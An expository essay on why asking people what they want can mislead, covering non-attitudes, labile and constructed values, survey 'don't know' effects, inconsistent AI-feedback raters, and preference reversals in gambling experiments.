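# Stated-preference elicitation: why directly asking people what outcomes they want can mislead

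## What does it mean to ask people what they want?

Stated-preference elicitation is the practice of finding out what people value by asking them. Doctors do it with patients, governments with citizens, and companies with customers. The answers can mislead even when people are honest. Suppose a clinic's questionnaire asks a patient how important it is to her to live as long as possible, and how important it is to be comfortable and suffer as little as possible. She sincerely rates both ten out of ten. Later she falls ill, and the treatment on offer would extend her life by some months but cause a good deal of pain. Her doctor can't tell from the questionnaire whether she would rather have the extra months or avoid the pain.

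Real patients answer this way. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey of about 800 adults in family practices, found a median rating of ten out of ten for both statements and only a weak correlation between them. If patients had weighed one aim against the other, those who rated length of life higher should have rated comfort lower, and the correlation should have been negative. Some of the ratings also had very little connection with the treatment the same patients said they would prefer. Such answers are not false, but they answer an easier question than the one the doctor will have to settle, which is how much of one aim to give up for the other.

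### Saying and choosing

A stated preference is what a person says she wants, or would choose, in answer to a question. A revealed preference is what an observer infers she wants from her actual choices. Elicitation is the procedure for getting a person to express a value, including the wording, the options and the response scale, and the asker is whoever designs and asks the question. According to *Elicitation of Preferences*, a volume from a symposium that the economist Daniel McFadden organised at Berkeley, economists have mostly rejected asking people what they want and inferred preferences from choices, while psychologists took asking as their main method.

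Economists can infer how much workers value safety by comparing the wages of jobs that differ in danger. If a roofer earns $2,000 a year more than a builder on the ground, and the jobs are otherwise the same, economists treat the $2,000 as the price workers put on the extra risk. This method requires a market and people who know what they are choosing between. But nobody buys or sells a clear view across a canyon, nobody alive has experienced the effects of today's waste storage on people five hundred years from now, and a healthy forty-year-old has no record of choices about how to die. For outcomes like these, asking is often the only way to learn anything about what people want.

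The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff describes other attractions of asking in *Risk*, a guide to public controversies that he wrote for a committee of the US National Research Council. Asking reveals people's current values and can directly address what interests a policymaker, whether that is a general verdict, a principle, or an exact trade-off, such as how much a person would pay to ensure some result. Respondents can say whatever they like, and they have to think about matters they might otherwise ignore. Politicians like the idea of letting the people speak. Asking also seems simple, though Fischhoff considers that simplicity superficial.

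He also has a stronger argument. To state her values, a worker only needs to know what she wants, but to act on them she must also find suitable jobs to choose from and judge their dangers correctly. Anyone who infers her values from her job has to assume that she did both. It therefore takes fewer inferences to learn a person's values from her words than from her actions, provided that she has the values in the first place.

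### The assumption behind asking

Researchers long assumed that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about how desirable various events are, even if they have never put them into numbers or words, and that careful questioning brings those opinions out. On this view, a question directs the respondent's attention to a topic but does not otherwise change her. In the same way, a patient has a temperature before anyone measures it, and a better thermometer gives a more accurate reading.

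Fischhoff and fellow psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein called this "an article of faith" in *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter first published in 1980. The chapter is about labile values, which are so loosely formed that small changes in the question change the answer. When people do not know what they want, or have difficulty judging it, the elicitation procedure can strongly influence the values they express.

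The chapter distinguishes three kinds of error that a question can induce. A confusing question produces random error: a person who scores the worth of a marsh out of 100 might write 40 today and 60 next week. A question that hints at a correct response produces systematic error, because it pushes many people the same way. A question can also draw out an unduly extreme judgement by suggesting that the respondent's opinion is clearer and more coherent than it is. Random error is the least worrying for anyone who wants an average, since it largely cancels out with enough respondents. The error from a shared hint remains however large the sample. False clarity may also be impossible to detect from the figures, because an offer of $35 looks the same whether the respondent has thought about marshes for years or first thought about them a minute ago.

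These errors matter because people act on the results. A decision maker who relies on such an answer may choose against her own interest, or act when she should wait. She may also stop thinking about an unfinished view because it now has a number attached.

The three psychologists thought that eliciting values always involves some influence, but they did not conclude that askers should stop asking. When a person's values are unformed, they saw a case for the asker openly helping her work out what she thinks, though even great care might not remove a basic conflict among her values. A quarter of a century later, in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) argued more generally that nobody can know what she wants in every possible situation, so people construct specific preferences from more basic values. To do this, they look for cues in their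 surroundings, which may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative.

### Ready answers and derived answers

The challenge leaves open how often people are in this position. Fischhoff took up that question in 1991 by analyzing what researchers in different fields assume about the values people hold before they are asked. At one extreme, people hold articulated values and have a ready answer to almost any specific question, if it is worded properly. At the other, they hold only a few firm but general basic values, such as wanting their children to be safe or disliking waste. They must work out the answer to a specific question from these on the spot. Fischhoff also allowed for a middle position, in which people have stable but partial perspectives that settle some new questions and leave others open.

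Two survey questions show the range of what people are asked. In 1978, American pollsters asked people whether, taking everything together, they were very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. In 1987, a group of economists asked people to recall the last time in the past month that they had tired easily, and to say how much they would have paid to be rid of the tiredness that one time. Most adults have had some practice with the pollsters' question, but it is hard to believe that many already had a price in mind for a single bout of tiredness.

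At one extreme, researchers who assume that people have ready answers can report a guess as a considered price. At the other, those who assume that people hold only basic values can discount a clear answer and insist on helping someone who already knew what she wanted.

Fischhoff therefore listed conditions that make people more likely to have a ready answer. It helps if the topic is familiar, so that they have had time to think about it, and affects them personally, so that they have had a reason to. It also helps if people discuss the topic in public and it is uncontroversial enough that they need not justify their tastes. The consequences should be few, similar enough to compare, certain, and within their own experience. They should not have to answer in two conflicting roles, such as taxpayer and parent. Ideally, they have seen the issue presented in several ways, can consider it apart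 from other issues, see what action it bears on, and are familiar with the way the question is asked.

The price of a cup of coffee meets nearly all of these conditions, while the value of a cleaner river in thirty years' time meets hardly any. Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, similarly applied the idea of constructed preferences to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, homes, surgical treatments and environments. In health care, *Uncertainty* describes people as often unsure of their own values, especially when outcomes are unfamiliar or benefits come with harms. One of its examples is an adolescent with cancer who must decide about preserving fertility before knowing how much parenthood will matter to them.

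People tend to have ready answers about familiar goods with prices, but for those goods an observer could look at their choices instead. Asking is most necessary where people are least likely to have ready answers. *The Industrial Green Game* (1997), a volume on environmental design and management, makes this point about the standard methods for learning public values, including contingent valuation, which asks people what they would pay for a change that has no market price. These methods assume that people have well-articulated values, but the volume calls this "most unlikely" on many environmental questions.

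Some evidence suggests that people hold general values but struggle to apply them to specific cases. Fischhoff (1997), in *Eliciting Environmental Values*, reported on work that used a proposed American energy tax and a river cleanup as test cases. Respondents seemed to understand that a limited budget constrains what they can give to environmental causes, but had difficulty applying this to a particular case. This is a progress report without figures, so the evidence is limited. Research on advanced cancer points the same way. According to *Design of, and enrollment in, the palliative care communication research initiative*, people who have never faced a treatment decision often start with uninformed or hypothetical preferences, and as they learn more, they move from aggressive treatment towards comfort far more often than the reverse. This pattern suggests that people are working out what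 their values imply rather than changing their answers at random, though it could also appear if the people informing them favoured comfort.

### Four steps from question to answer

Dividing the act of answering into steps helps locate the errors more exactly. The survey psychologists Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski describe four steps in *Cognitive processes underlying context effects in attitude measurement*. Suppose a city asks its residents to rate, from 1 to 7, how important cleaning up the river is to them.

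1. **Understanding the question.** A resident has to decide whether "clean" means fit to swim in or merely free of smell, and whether she may consider who pays. The error here is misinterpretation: she answers a different question from the one the asker had in mind. Even plain words leave room for it. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong uses the example of a survey item about how many alcoholic drinks a person has in a typical day, and anyone who drinks only on Saturdays will see the problem.

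2. **Finding relevant values.** She searches her memory for beliefs and feelings about the river. The error is incomplete retrieval. She may recall fishing there as a child and forget the flood defences that the same money could buy. Earlier questions can make some beliefs come to mind more easily than others.

3. **Combining them into a judgement.** She now has to weigh what she has found. The error is faulty weighing, or none at all. The patients who gave ten out of ten both to long life and to comfort may well have understood each statement and consulted real feelings about it, without setting one against the other.

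4. **Expressing the judgement on the scale.** She turns her view into a number. The error is distortion in translation, since the same strength of feeling may be a 5 to one resident and a 7 to her neighbour. If she thinks she has already made her point in an earlier answer, she may also leave it out of this one.

Inconsistent answers do not by themselves prove that a person's values are labile, or unstable. *Expression Theory and the measurement of apparently labile values* (1989) argues that systematic inconsistencies can come from the way people express an inner evaluation on different response scales. A person's ratings, prices and choices might then disagree even though her underlying preference stays the same.

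In *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, Fischhoff (2005) starts the process with the asker, who must specify the question. The respondent then has to understand its terms, derive a value for that specific question from her more general basic values, and express it in a public form. Tourangeau and Rasinski instead treat attitudes as structures in long-term memory, which the respondent retrieves. The difference matters in practice because a reminder may be enough for a respondent who has forgotten something, while one who has never worked out her view needs time and perhaps help.

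Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, found that the four-step scheme was still generating useful research but neglected motivation and social pressure. A bored respondent can skimp on every step, and one who wants to look good can reach a judgement and then adjust it before answering. There is also little direct evidence that people go through the steps in this order. The scheme is more useful as a checklist of possible sources of error than as a description of how everyone answers.

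### When a measurement of preference fails

Researchers have no independent measure of people's values to check their answers against, so they compare answers with each other. These tests are based on a principle of invariance, which Slovic divides into two requirements. Description invariance requires that a person's preferences stay the same under equivalent descriptions of the options. For example, a patient should want an operation equally whether the surgeon says that 90 in 100 patients survive or that 10 in 100 die. Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of asking produce the same order of preference.

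One can find the heavier of two stones by putting them on opposite sides of a pan balance, or by weighing each separately on a scale and comparing the readings. Both methods give the same answer. Asking people to choose between two options is like using the pan balance, and asking them to price or rate each option is like weighing the stones separately.

Procedure invariance has a precise definition when people value options in money. Let C(B) be the amount of money a person says an option B is worth to her, and let X be any amount of money. Procedure invariance holds if she prefers B to X exactly when C(B) is greater than X, and is indifferent between them exactly when C(B) equals X. For example, if she says a concert ticket is worth $40 to her, she should choose the ticket over $30 but give it up for $50.

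Suppose a person chooses option A over option B. If procedure invariance holds, A is worth C(A) to her and B is worth C(B). If her preferences are also transitive, meaning that she prefers x to z whenever she prefers x to y and y to z, then C(A) must be larger than C(B). So a person who chooses A but puts a higher price on B has violated procedure invariance, transitivity, or both. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, and they have produced it in many experiments. This matters for economics because, without procedure invariance, economists cannot represent a person's preferences as the maximisation of utility, a single measure of how much she values each outcome.

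When a person's answers fail a consistency test, the test does not show which answer is wrong. If she states a higher price for an option than her choices imply, researchers say that she overpriced it, but Slovic warns that using this term does not establish that the choice is her true preference and the price is the mistake. Passing the test does not prove that the answers are sound, either. A scale that reads two kilos too heavy still ranks stones correctly by weight, and two questions that contain the same hint can produce answers that agree perfectly.

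Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if people rank the same options differently depending on the procedure used to elicit the ranking. He quotes Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, who compare three views of values to three baseball umpires. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. Values might similarly be like body temperature, which people report as best they can, perhaps with bias. The second calls pitches as they are, and values might be like the multiplication table, which people simply know. The third insists that pitches are nothing until he calls them, and people might likewise form their values in the course of answering. Slovic thinks the experiments best support this last view.

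## Do people already hold the preferences they are asked about?

If people form their values while answering, the same person may answer the same question differently on another day. The political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same American voters gave to the same public policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In 1964 he reported that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had picked a side at random.

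Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate that followed, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 between answers to the policy questions two years apart. A correlation of 1 would mean that people stayed in exactly the same order from left to right, and 0 would mean that their earlier answers did not help predict their later ones. The same people were much more consistent about which party they supported, so they were not answering every question carelessly. Their policy answers were most stable on school desegregation and least stable on whether the government should leave areas like housing and electric power to private business.

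Converse had two reasons to doubt that many respondents had changed their minds. The totals on each side hardly moved, so the number of people moving left would have had to match the number moving right almost exactly. And a person's answer in 1956 predicted her answer in 1960 about as well as her answer in 1958 did. If people had been gradually changing their views, their answers should have changed more over four years than over two.

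Converse concluded that the public consisted mainly of two groups. One had firm opinions that never changed. The other had no opinion but answered anyway, more or less at random, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes.

Suppose that 30 people in 100 have a firm view and the other 70 pick one of two sides at random in each interview. Over two interviews, the 30 will choose the same side both times, and so will 35 of the 70 by chance. More than half of the 65 people who look consistent are therefore guessing. Everyone who switched sides was also guessing, so in a third interview the switchers should split evenly between the two sides.

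This model fitted the answers to the question about housing and power almost perfectly across the three interviews. Converse estimated that less than 20 percent of the electorate had a real opinion on that question. The model fitted the other questions a little less well, which he attributed to a small third group who had really changed their minds.

### Three explanations for the same figures

Christopher Achen reanalyzed the same interviews in 1975 and reached a very different conclusion: "Measurement error is primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents." On his account, most people had stable opinions, but the questions were too vague to measure them reliably. For example, a voter who wants public power stations and private house-building has a clear view, but she has no clear answer to the question that combines housing and power. She may think of power stations in one interview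 and houses in the next, and so give different answers.

Achen's explanation can produce the same figures as Converse's. Suppose all 100 people have a real leaning, 50 each way, but the question is so vague that each person gives the answer she leans towards only 77 times in 100. Her answers in two interviews will match if she gives her usual answer both times (0.77 × 0.77, or 0.593) or the other answer both times (0.23 × 0.23, or 0.053). The probability of a match is therefore just under 0.65, or about 13 in 20 again. The result is the same whether two years or four pass between the interviews, because nobody's leaning changes.

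The third interview does not help distinguish people with opinions from people who are guessing either. Of the people who switched from left to right, half lean left and answered against their leaning the second time, and half lean right and did so the first time. Their third answers will therefore split evenly, just as they would if they were guessing. At least in this simplified case, the pattern that Converse attributed to people without opinions would appear even if everybody had one.

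John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed a third explanation in 1992. They thought that most people have no single opinion on a political question, but hold a mixture of considerations that point in different directions. A woman asked about welfare may believe that nobody should go hungry, that benefits discourage work, and that her own taxes are too high. She answers from whichever considerations come to mind at the time, so a single answer reflects only part of what she thinks. If about three-quarters of her considerations favour one side, and she answers from the first one she thinks of, she will take that side about three times in four. This is close to the figure in the previous example, but here the cause is ambivalence rather than vague wording or a lack of views.

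Zaller and Feldman analyzed a 1987 pilot survey in which interviewers asked people to say what was on their minds as they answered, then repeated the questions about a month later. Many people mentioned considerations on both sides, and those whose remarks were more mixed tended to give less stable answers. This supports the idea that people answer by sampling from mixed considerations, although someone with no opinion might also make mixed remarks if an interviewer asked her to explain her answer.

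Since the three explanations can produce the same answers, telling them apart requires a different kind of evidence:

- If people lack opinions, the unstable answers should come mainly from those who know and care little about the topic. Many of them should also accept an easy chance to say that they have no opinion.
- If vague questions are to blame, a more exact question should steady the answers of nearly everyone. So should averaging several questions on the same topic, because the errors partly cancel out.
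- If people draw on mixed considerations, reminding them of one consideration just before they answer should move their answers in a predictable direction.

Unlike all of these, a real change of mind should produce a new answer that lasts, and two answers given ten minutes apart should agree more often than two given a year apart.

Converse had some evidence of the first kind. From the parts of the interviews where people talked freely, he picked out those who had raised a particular issue without prompting. Their answers to the set question on that issue were nearly as stable as party loyalty. If the wording had been the whole problem, these people should have had trouble with it too. His second, weaker argument was that about 9 in 10 members of Congress would, he thought, keep to the same side over two years, which would show that the questions worked well enough for people who understood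 politics. But Smith points out that Converse had no repeated interviews with politicians and that the questions they answered were often notably different.

Smith also objects to the sharp line between people with opinions and people without them. Converse's own descriptions of a non-attitude range from having no belief at all to having a feeling formed on the spot. The latter could be a sincere response from someone who understands the issue but has never considered it before. Smith therefore prefers a continuum. This seems right, and it matters for anyone who wants to use the answers, because a government learns nothing about what a citizen wants from a guess but may learn something from a first reaction, provided that nobody mistakes it for a settled demand.

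### A law that did not exist

Researchers can test whether people answer without having an opinion by asking about a made-up issue. In an experiment published in 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third said they agreed or disagreed with repealing it. When interviewers began by asking whether people had an opinion on the matter, the share who gave one fell to roughly a tenth or less.

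The *Washington Post* repeated the question in 1995, on the twentieth anniversary of the imaginary law, and 43 percent of respondents gave an opinion. In another version, the newspaper told some people that President Clinton wanted to repeal the act and others that Republicans in Congress did. Even more people answered, and they tended to follow their party. Since they had no view of the law, they worked out a reply from their view of the politicians.

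The same thing can happen without a party cue. "Public Affairs Act" sounds like a law that gives the government more to do, so a person who distrusts the government can sensibly say she supports repealing it. Her answer expresses a real general attitude, but anyone who reports it as a view about a particular law is mistaken.

Most surveys ask about real things, and people know something about many of them, so it doesn't follow that a third of the answers to every survey are empty. But offering a "don't know" option also changes how people answer questions about real things. According to Smith, the share of people who choose "don't know" typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points when a survey explicitly offers it. In the 1978 General Social Survey, a large national survey of American attitudes, 4.7 percent of respondents did not place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative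 when the interviewer didn't mention "don't know", compared with 22.4 percent when the interviewer did.

Some people also give opinions on subjects they know little about. Smith cites a Gallup poll in which 96 percent of Americans had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget, but 25 percent did not know whether it was then balanced and another 8 percent wrongly thought that it was. Of those who considered a balanced budget very important, 65 percent knew that it was not balanced, compared with 85 percent of those who considered it unimportant. In an older study of adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, between 14 and 47 percent of the people who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion on it.

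Ignorance of this kind does not prove that a person has no preference. Someone who hates debt can want a balanced budget without knowing the state of the national accounts. But she is less likely to know how much spending she would give up for it, which is usually what a government needs to find out.

A "don't know" option lets people with no opinion say so, but it also lets people whose opinion is hard to express avoid the work of expressing it. Someone who ticks "don't know" may have no opinion, may be torn between two things she cares about, or may want to finish the survey quickly.

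### When people cannot rank their own lives

The examples so far concern politics, which many people rarely think about. *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (Burone and Decancq, 2026), a working paper from the University of Antwerp, tests whether people do better when asked about their own lives. It uses a February 2022 survey of 2,050 Dutch adults. Each respondent first saw summary measures of her own income, health and social relations, and could correct them. She then compared her present life with an alternative in which she would have perfect health and perfect social relations but less money.

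The aim was to find her equivalent income. This is the income that, together with perfect health and social relations, would give her a life she considers exactly as good as the one she has. Economists can use it to compare the well-being of people whose lives differ in several ways. But the measure usually relies on the assumption that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two lives, a person can say which she prefers or that they are equally good.

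The method works by repeatedly halving a range. Suppose a woman has an income of €1,800 a month, which was about the average in the survey. The first question is whether she would prefer her own life or one with perfect health and social relations but €900 a month. If she would prefer the second life, her equivalent income must be below €900, and the next question lowers the amount to €450. If she would then rather keep her own life, her equivalent income lies between €450 and €900, and the third question uses €675. Ten rounds would narrow the range to less than €2.

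At every step, she can also answer "don't know". The questions then stop, and the researchers keep the range they have reached. If she gives this answer at €675, they record that her equivalent income lies between €450 and €900.

Twenty-six percent of respondents chose "don't know" at least once, and most of them did so early on. They also spent longer on the question where they gave up than would be expected if they were rushing through. People in poorer health were more likely to choose "don't know", perhaps because perfect health was further from their present lives. People who said the questions had made them think were also more likely to choose it.

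This evidence counts against laziness as the explanation, but it does not show that all of these people lacked a preference. Those who found the questions unclear were also more likely to say "don't know", as Achen would expect. That answer also ended the series, so anyone who had noticed this could use it to finish early. Burone and Decancq do not claim to know the cause. They say some people may find the trade-off unfamiliar or may not have finished forming a preference, while others may be unable to compare health, money and friendship on any common scale. More thought might help the first two groups but might not help the third.

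A forced choice would have hidden this uncertainty. The woman who did not know what to say at €675 would have had to choose an option there and at each later figure. Her equivalent income would then have looked accurate to within €2, just like that of a neighbour who was sure of every answer.

The difference matters if a government wants to help the worst-off. To rank everyone, it must turn each range into a single number. Burone and Decancq write this as

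w = (1 − α) × lower bound + α × upper bound,

where w is the person's measured well-being and α is a number from 0 to 1. For a range of €450 to €900, setting α at 0 gives €450, setting it at 0.5 gives €675, and setting it at 1 gives €900. The survey answers cannot say which is correct, because the respondent herself did not say. Someone has to decide how to treat her uncertainty.

That decision changes who counts as badly off. Fewer than half of the people in the bottom tenth by their lower bounds were still there by their upper bounds. About 65 percent of the people in the bottom tenth by lower bound had said "don't know", and the group's average income was €1,606 a month, compared with €1,075 for the bottom tenth by upper bound. A policy based on the lower bounds would therefore give priority to many people mainly because they were unsure, ahead of others who had clearly said that their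 lives were going badly, even though it looks cautious because it helps anyone who might be doing badly.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Companies that build AI systems also depend on people's answers. They often ask people to rate a chatbot's replies, then train the system to produce replies like the highly rated ones. Researchers can check the resulting large collections of ratings for consistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two such collections and argued that many ratings do not express real preferences.

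In one collection of ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person had rated the same reply to the same message more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers sorted the 44 cases by likely cause. They classed 57 percent as non-attitudes and 32 percent as preferences constructed on the spot, and attributed nearly all the rest to confusion or carelessness.

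These percentages are less informative than they look because the researchers classed a case as a non-attitude mainly when they could not imagine anyone having a stable preference about that kind of message. That criterion makes it unsurprising that they put every unstable rating of a greeting in this category, but none of the unstable ratings of moral or political replies. The greeting ratings might instead vary with what the rater is looking for, since someone checking for mistakes might give a polite but empty reply 100, while someone hoping for an interesting conversation might give it 10. The researchers acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently. They also looked only at inconsistent ratings, so their results cannot show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

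In the second collection, people rated how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer various requests. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of the requests. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Because this difference goes mostly in one direction, adding more raters would not remove it.

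For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency across different requests on the same theme, such as self-harm, rather than across repeated answers to the same request. They calculated how widely a person's scores varied within a theme, then divided this by the variation in random sets of her ratings of the same size. A ratio near 1 means that her scores within the theme were as scattered as her scores in general.

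A high ratio could come from someone who was not paying attention or from someone who read carefully. A careful reader who gives 10 to a question about how to recognise the signs of self-harm and 95 to a request for methods will have scores that vary a great deal, with good reason. Someone who gives 90 to everything that mentions self-harm will look much more consistent. The 18.6 percent therefore shows that the verdict depends on whose ratings count, not that the people whose ratings were dropped had no preferences.

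Some verdicts would change with almost any change in the group. The researchers also simulated panels of five raters, because companies often use only a few people for each item. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of raters flipped the verdict on 17 requests, compared with 11 for panels from the less consistent half. When opinion is almost evenly divided, a small panel can produce either result even if every rater knows what she thinks. In the full collection, people's scores varied less on average within a theme than in random sets of their ratings, so most people were responding to something in the content rather than guessing.

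### The same patients, a few days later

A better test repeats the same difficult question and gives people time to reconsider it. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in characteristics such as number of dependent children, years of life they would gain, time on the waiting list and past drinking. The main results come from 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Each session contained 60 choices, including six pairs of patients that appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their characteristics so that people would not recognise the repeats.

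On average, people gave their less frequent answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would do so about 34 to 38 percent of the time over six to ten repetitions, so most people in the study evidently had some view about who should get the kidney.

People's answers were more consistent when nearly all the characteristics favoured the same patient than when some favoured one patient and some the other. People who took longer to answer also tended to be somewhat less consistent. If inattention were the main cause, we would expect the quick answers to be less reliable. The pattern looks more like the mixed considerations that Zaller and Feldman described. A person may think that both children and waiting time matter without having a fixed idea of how many years on the list should outweigh one more child.

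There were also signs of change over time. For each session, the researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each characteristic. A person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Among the 153 people who were least stable on both measures, a model fitted to one session usually predicted later choices less accurately as time passed. Constant noise would make the predictions poor from the start but not steadily poorer, so something about how these people chose was changing.

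People's choices can shift without a considered change of mind. Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer characteristics in later sessions, and Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. These people may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case their later choices are the better guide to what they want. Or they may have tired of comparing eight characteristics and fallen back on one or two, in which case their earlier choices are the better guide. Both explanations would produce the same record of choices, and the researchers conclude that telling them apart requires some information about people's reasons.

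## Why does the form of a question change the answer?

The people in the kidney study sometimes gave different answers to the same question on different days. Changing the form of a question has a more predictable effect, because it moves many people's answers in the same direction. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with gambles, where anyone can calculate what each option is worth on average and check whether a person's answers are consistent.

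### One person, two rankings

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students about pairs of bets. Each pair had a P bet, with a high probability of a small win, and a $ bet, with a lower probability of a large win. One pair was:

- P bet: a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1.
- $ bet: a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

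The expected value of a bet is the average result per play if someone plays it many times. To find it, multiply each outcome by its probability and add the results:

P bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

$ bet: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

The bets are worth almost the same on average, so it is reasonable to prefer either one. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and stated the lowest price they would sell it for.

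The students chose the P bet 51 percent of the time, but in 83 percent of those cases they later put a higher price on the $ bet. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they had chosen a P bet. When students had chosen the $ bet, they put a higher price on the P bet only 6 percent of the time.

On average, the students priced the P bets 7 cents below their expected value and the $ bets $3.56 above it. A student who followed these averages for the pair above would ask $3.88 for the P bet and $7.50 for the $ bet. If he had chosen the P bet, no single ranking would fit both his choice and his prices, because his prices put the $ bet first.

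The student could also lose money this way. Suppose an experimenter sells him the $ bet for $7.50, which is what he says it is worth. He would rather have the P bet, so he agrees to swap. The experimenter then buys the P bet back for $3.88, which is what he says that one is worth. He has lost $3.62 and owns neither bet, and the experimenter can start again. Economists call this a money pump.

The students don't seem to have chosen carelessly, because they reported fairly strong preferences for the bets they chose. They rated each preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the average was 2.94. It was just as high for the choices that their prices later contradicted as for the others. Without these ratings, careless choice would be a plausible explanation. If all the students had valued the $ bet more but chosen by tossing a coin, half of them would have chosen the P bet and nearly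 all would have priced the $ bet higher, which is close to what happened.

### Attempts to remove the effect

The bets in this experiment were imaginary, so the students had little reason to think hard. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore ran a smaller experiment in which 14 students played the bets for money. The students went through the same six pairs of bets three times, choosing one bet from each pair. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier choices and encouraged them to change any that did not reflect their true feelings.

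The experimenter also gave the students a reason to state honest prices. After a student named a price for a bet, a roulette wheel determined an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for that amount. Otherwise he played the bet. Asking for more than the bet was worth to him could only hurt him. If a bet was worth $4 to him but he asked for $6, he would miss the chance to sell it for $5.

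Even so, when students chose the P bet, they put a higher price on the $ bet 56 percent of the time. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student had chosen a P bet over a $ bet in all three rounds, but had priced the P bet at 400 points each time and the $ bet at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

The researchers interviewed 11 students who had reversed their preferences and tried to persuade them to change their answers. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after the interviewer explained the money pump, and two refused. So most did not defend the inconsistency once they saw it, but the interviewers pressed harder when students resisted, and some students may have given in to please them.

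Lichtenstein and Slovic then repeated the experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas and reported the results in 1973 in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. One P bet offered 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The matching $ bet offered 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both have an expected value of 9 chips.

Gamblers chose the two bets about equally often. According to Slovic, they set the higher selling price on the $ bet about 88 percent of the time overall, and 87 percent of the time among people who had chosen the P bet. A gambler's choice therefore barely helped predict which bet he would price higher. The casino's customers also reversed their preferences between bets that would lose money on average.

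Economists had good reason to hope that preference reversal came from flaws in the experiments. David Grether and Charles Plott, in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), set out "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics." They listed 13 criticisms and other possible explanations. For example, students might not care enough about the outcome, or might ask a high selling price out of habit from bargaining. Some might have no preference but have to choose anyway. Participants might also behave strangely because they knew the experimenters were psychologists.

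Grether and Plott paid people according to their answers, let them say they were indifferent, tested whether bargaining explained the reversals, and had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, the reversals persisted. Other economists tried larger payoffs, and one placed the money on a desk in front of each participant. That study found somewhat fewer reversals than Grether and Plott's, but still a substantial number.

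Slovic reports that two teams of economists finally eliminated preference reversals in market settings where people made repeated decisions, received feedback and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency. One team was Cox and Grether, whose 1996 paper, *The preference reversal phenomenon*, compared market and non-market settings to find out why people behaved differently in them. Collins and James (2015) describe its results more cautiously, as a reduction in the number of reversals.

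These results are more reassuring for economists who study experienced traders than for people who run surveys. A patient usually answers a questionnaire about her care only once, and nobody shows her what she would lose because of her answers. People who face harsh penalties may also learn to give consistent answers, but that doesn't show which of their earlier answers was right.

### Why choices and prices disagree

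A preference reversal could arise because people's choices are inconsistent with each other, or because the prices they put on bets do not match their choices. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these explanations by adding a fixed sum of money as a third option alongside the usual pair of bets.

Suppose a woman chooses the P bet over the $ bet, but prices the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $7. The researchers also ask her to choose between $5 and each of the bets. They analyze only cases like this one, where the fixed sum lies between the two prices. There are four possible results:

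- If she prefers the $ bet to $5, and $5 to the P bet, her choices go in a circle. She prefers P to $, $ to the money, and the money to P.
- If she prefers $5 to both bets, she has overpriced the $ bet. She said it was worth $7 but would rather have $5.
- If she prefers both bets to $5, she has underpriced the P bet. She said it was worth $4 but would rather have it than $5.
- If she prefers the P bet to $5, and $5 to the $ bet, she has done both.

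Only 10 percent of the reversals came from circular choices. In the other 90 percent, the prices did not match the choices, which violates procedure invariance. Overpricing of the $ bet alone, meaning a price too high to fit the person's choices, accounted for nearly two-thirds of all the reversals.

Lichtenstein and Slovic had already suggested how this happens. Someone pricing an attractive bet starts with the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards for the chance of losing. For the P bet above, she starts at $4, which is close to the bet's value, so she needs to adjust very little. For the $ bet, she starts at $16 and needs to adjust a great deal, and people usually don't adjust far enough. When people choose between two bets, they can compare the probabilities, wins and losses directly, and they have no obvious number to start from.

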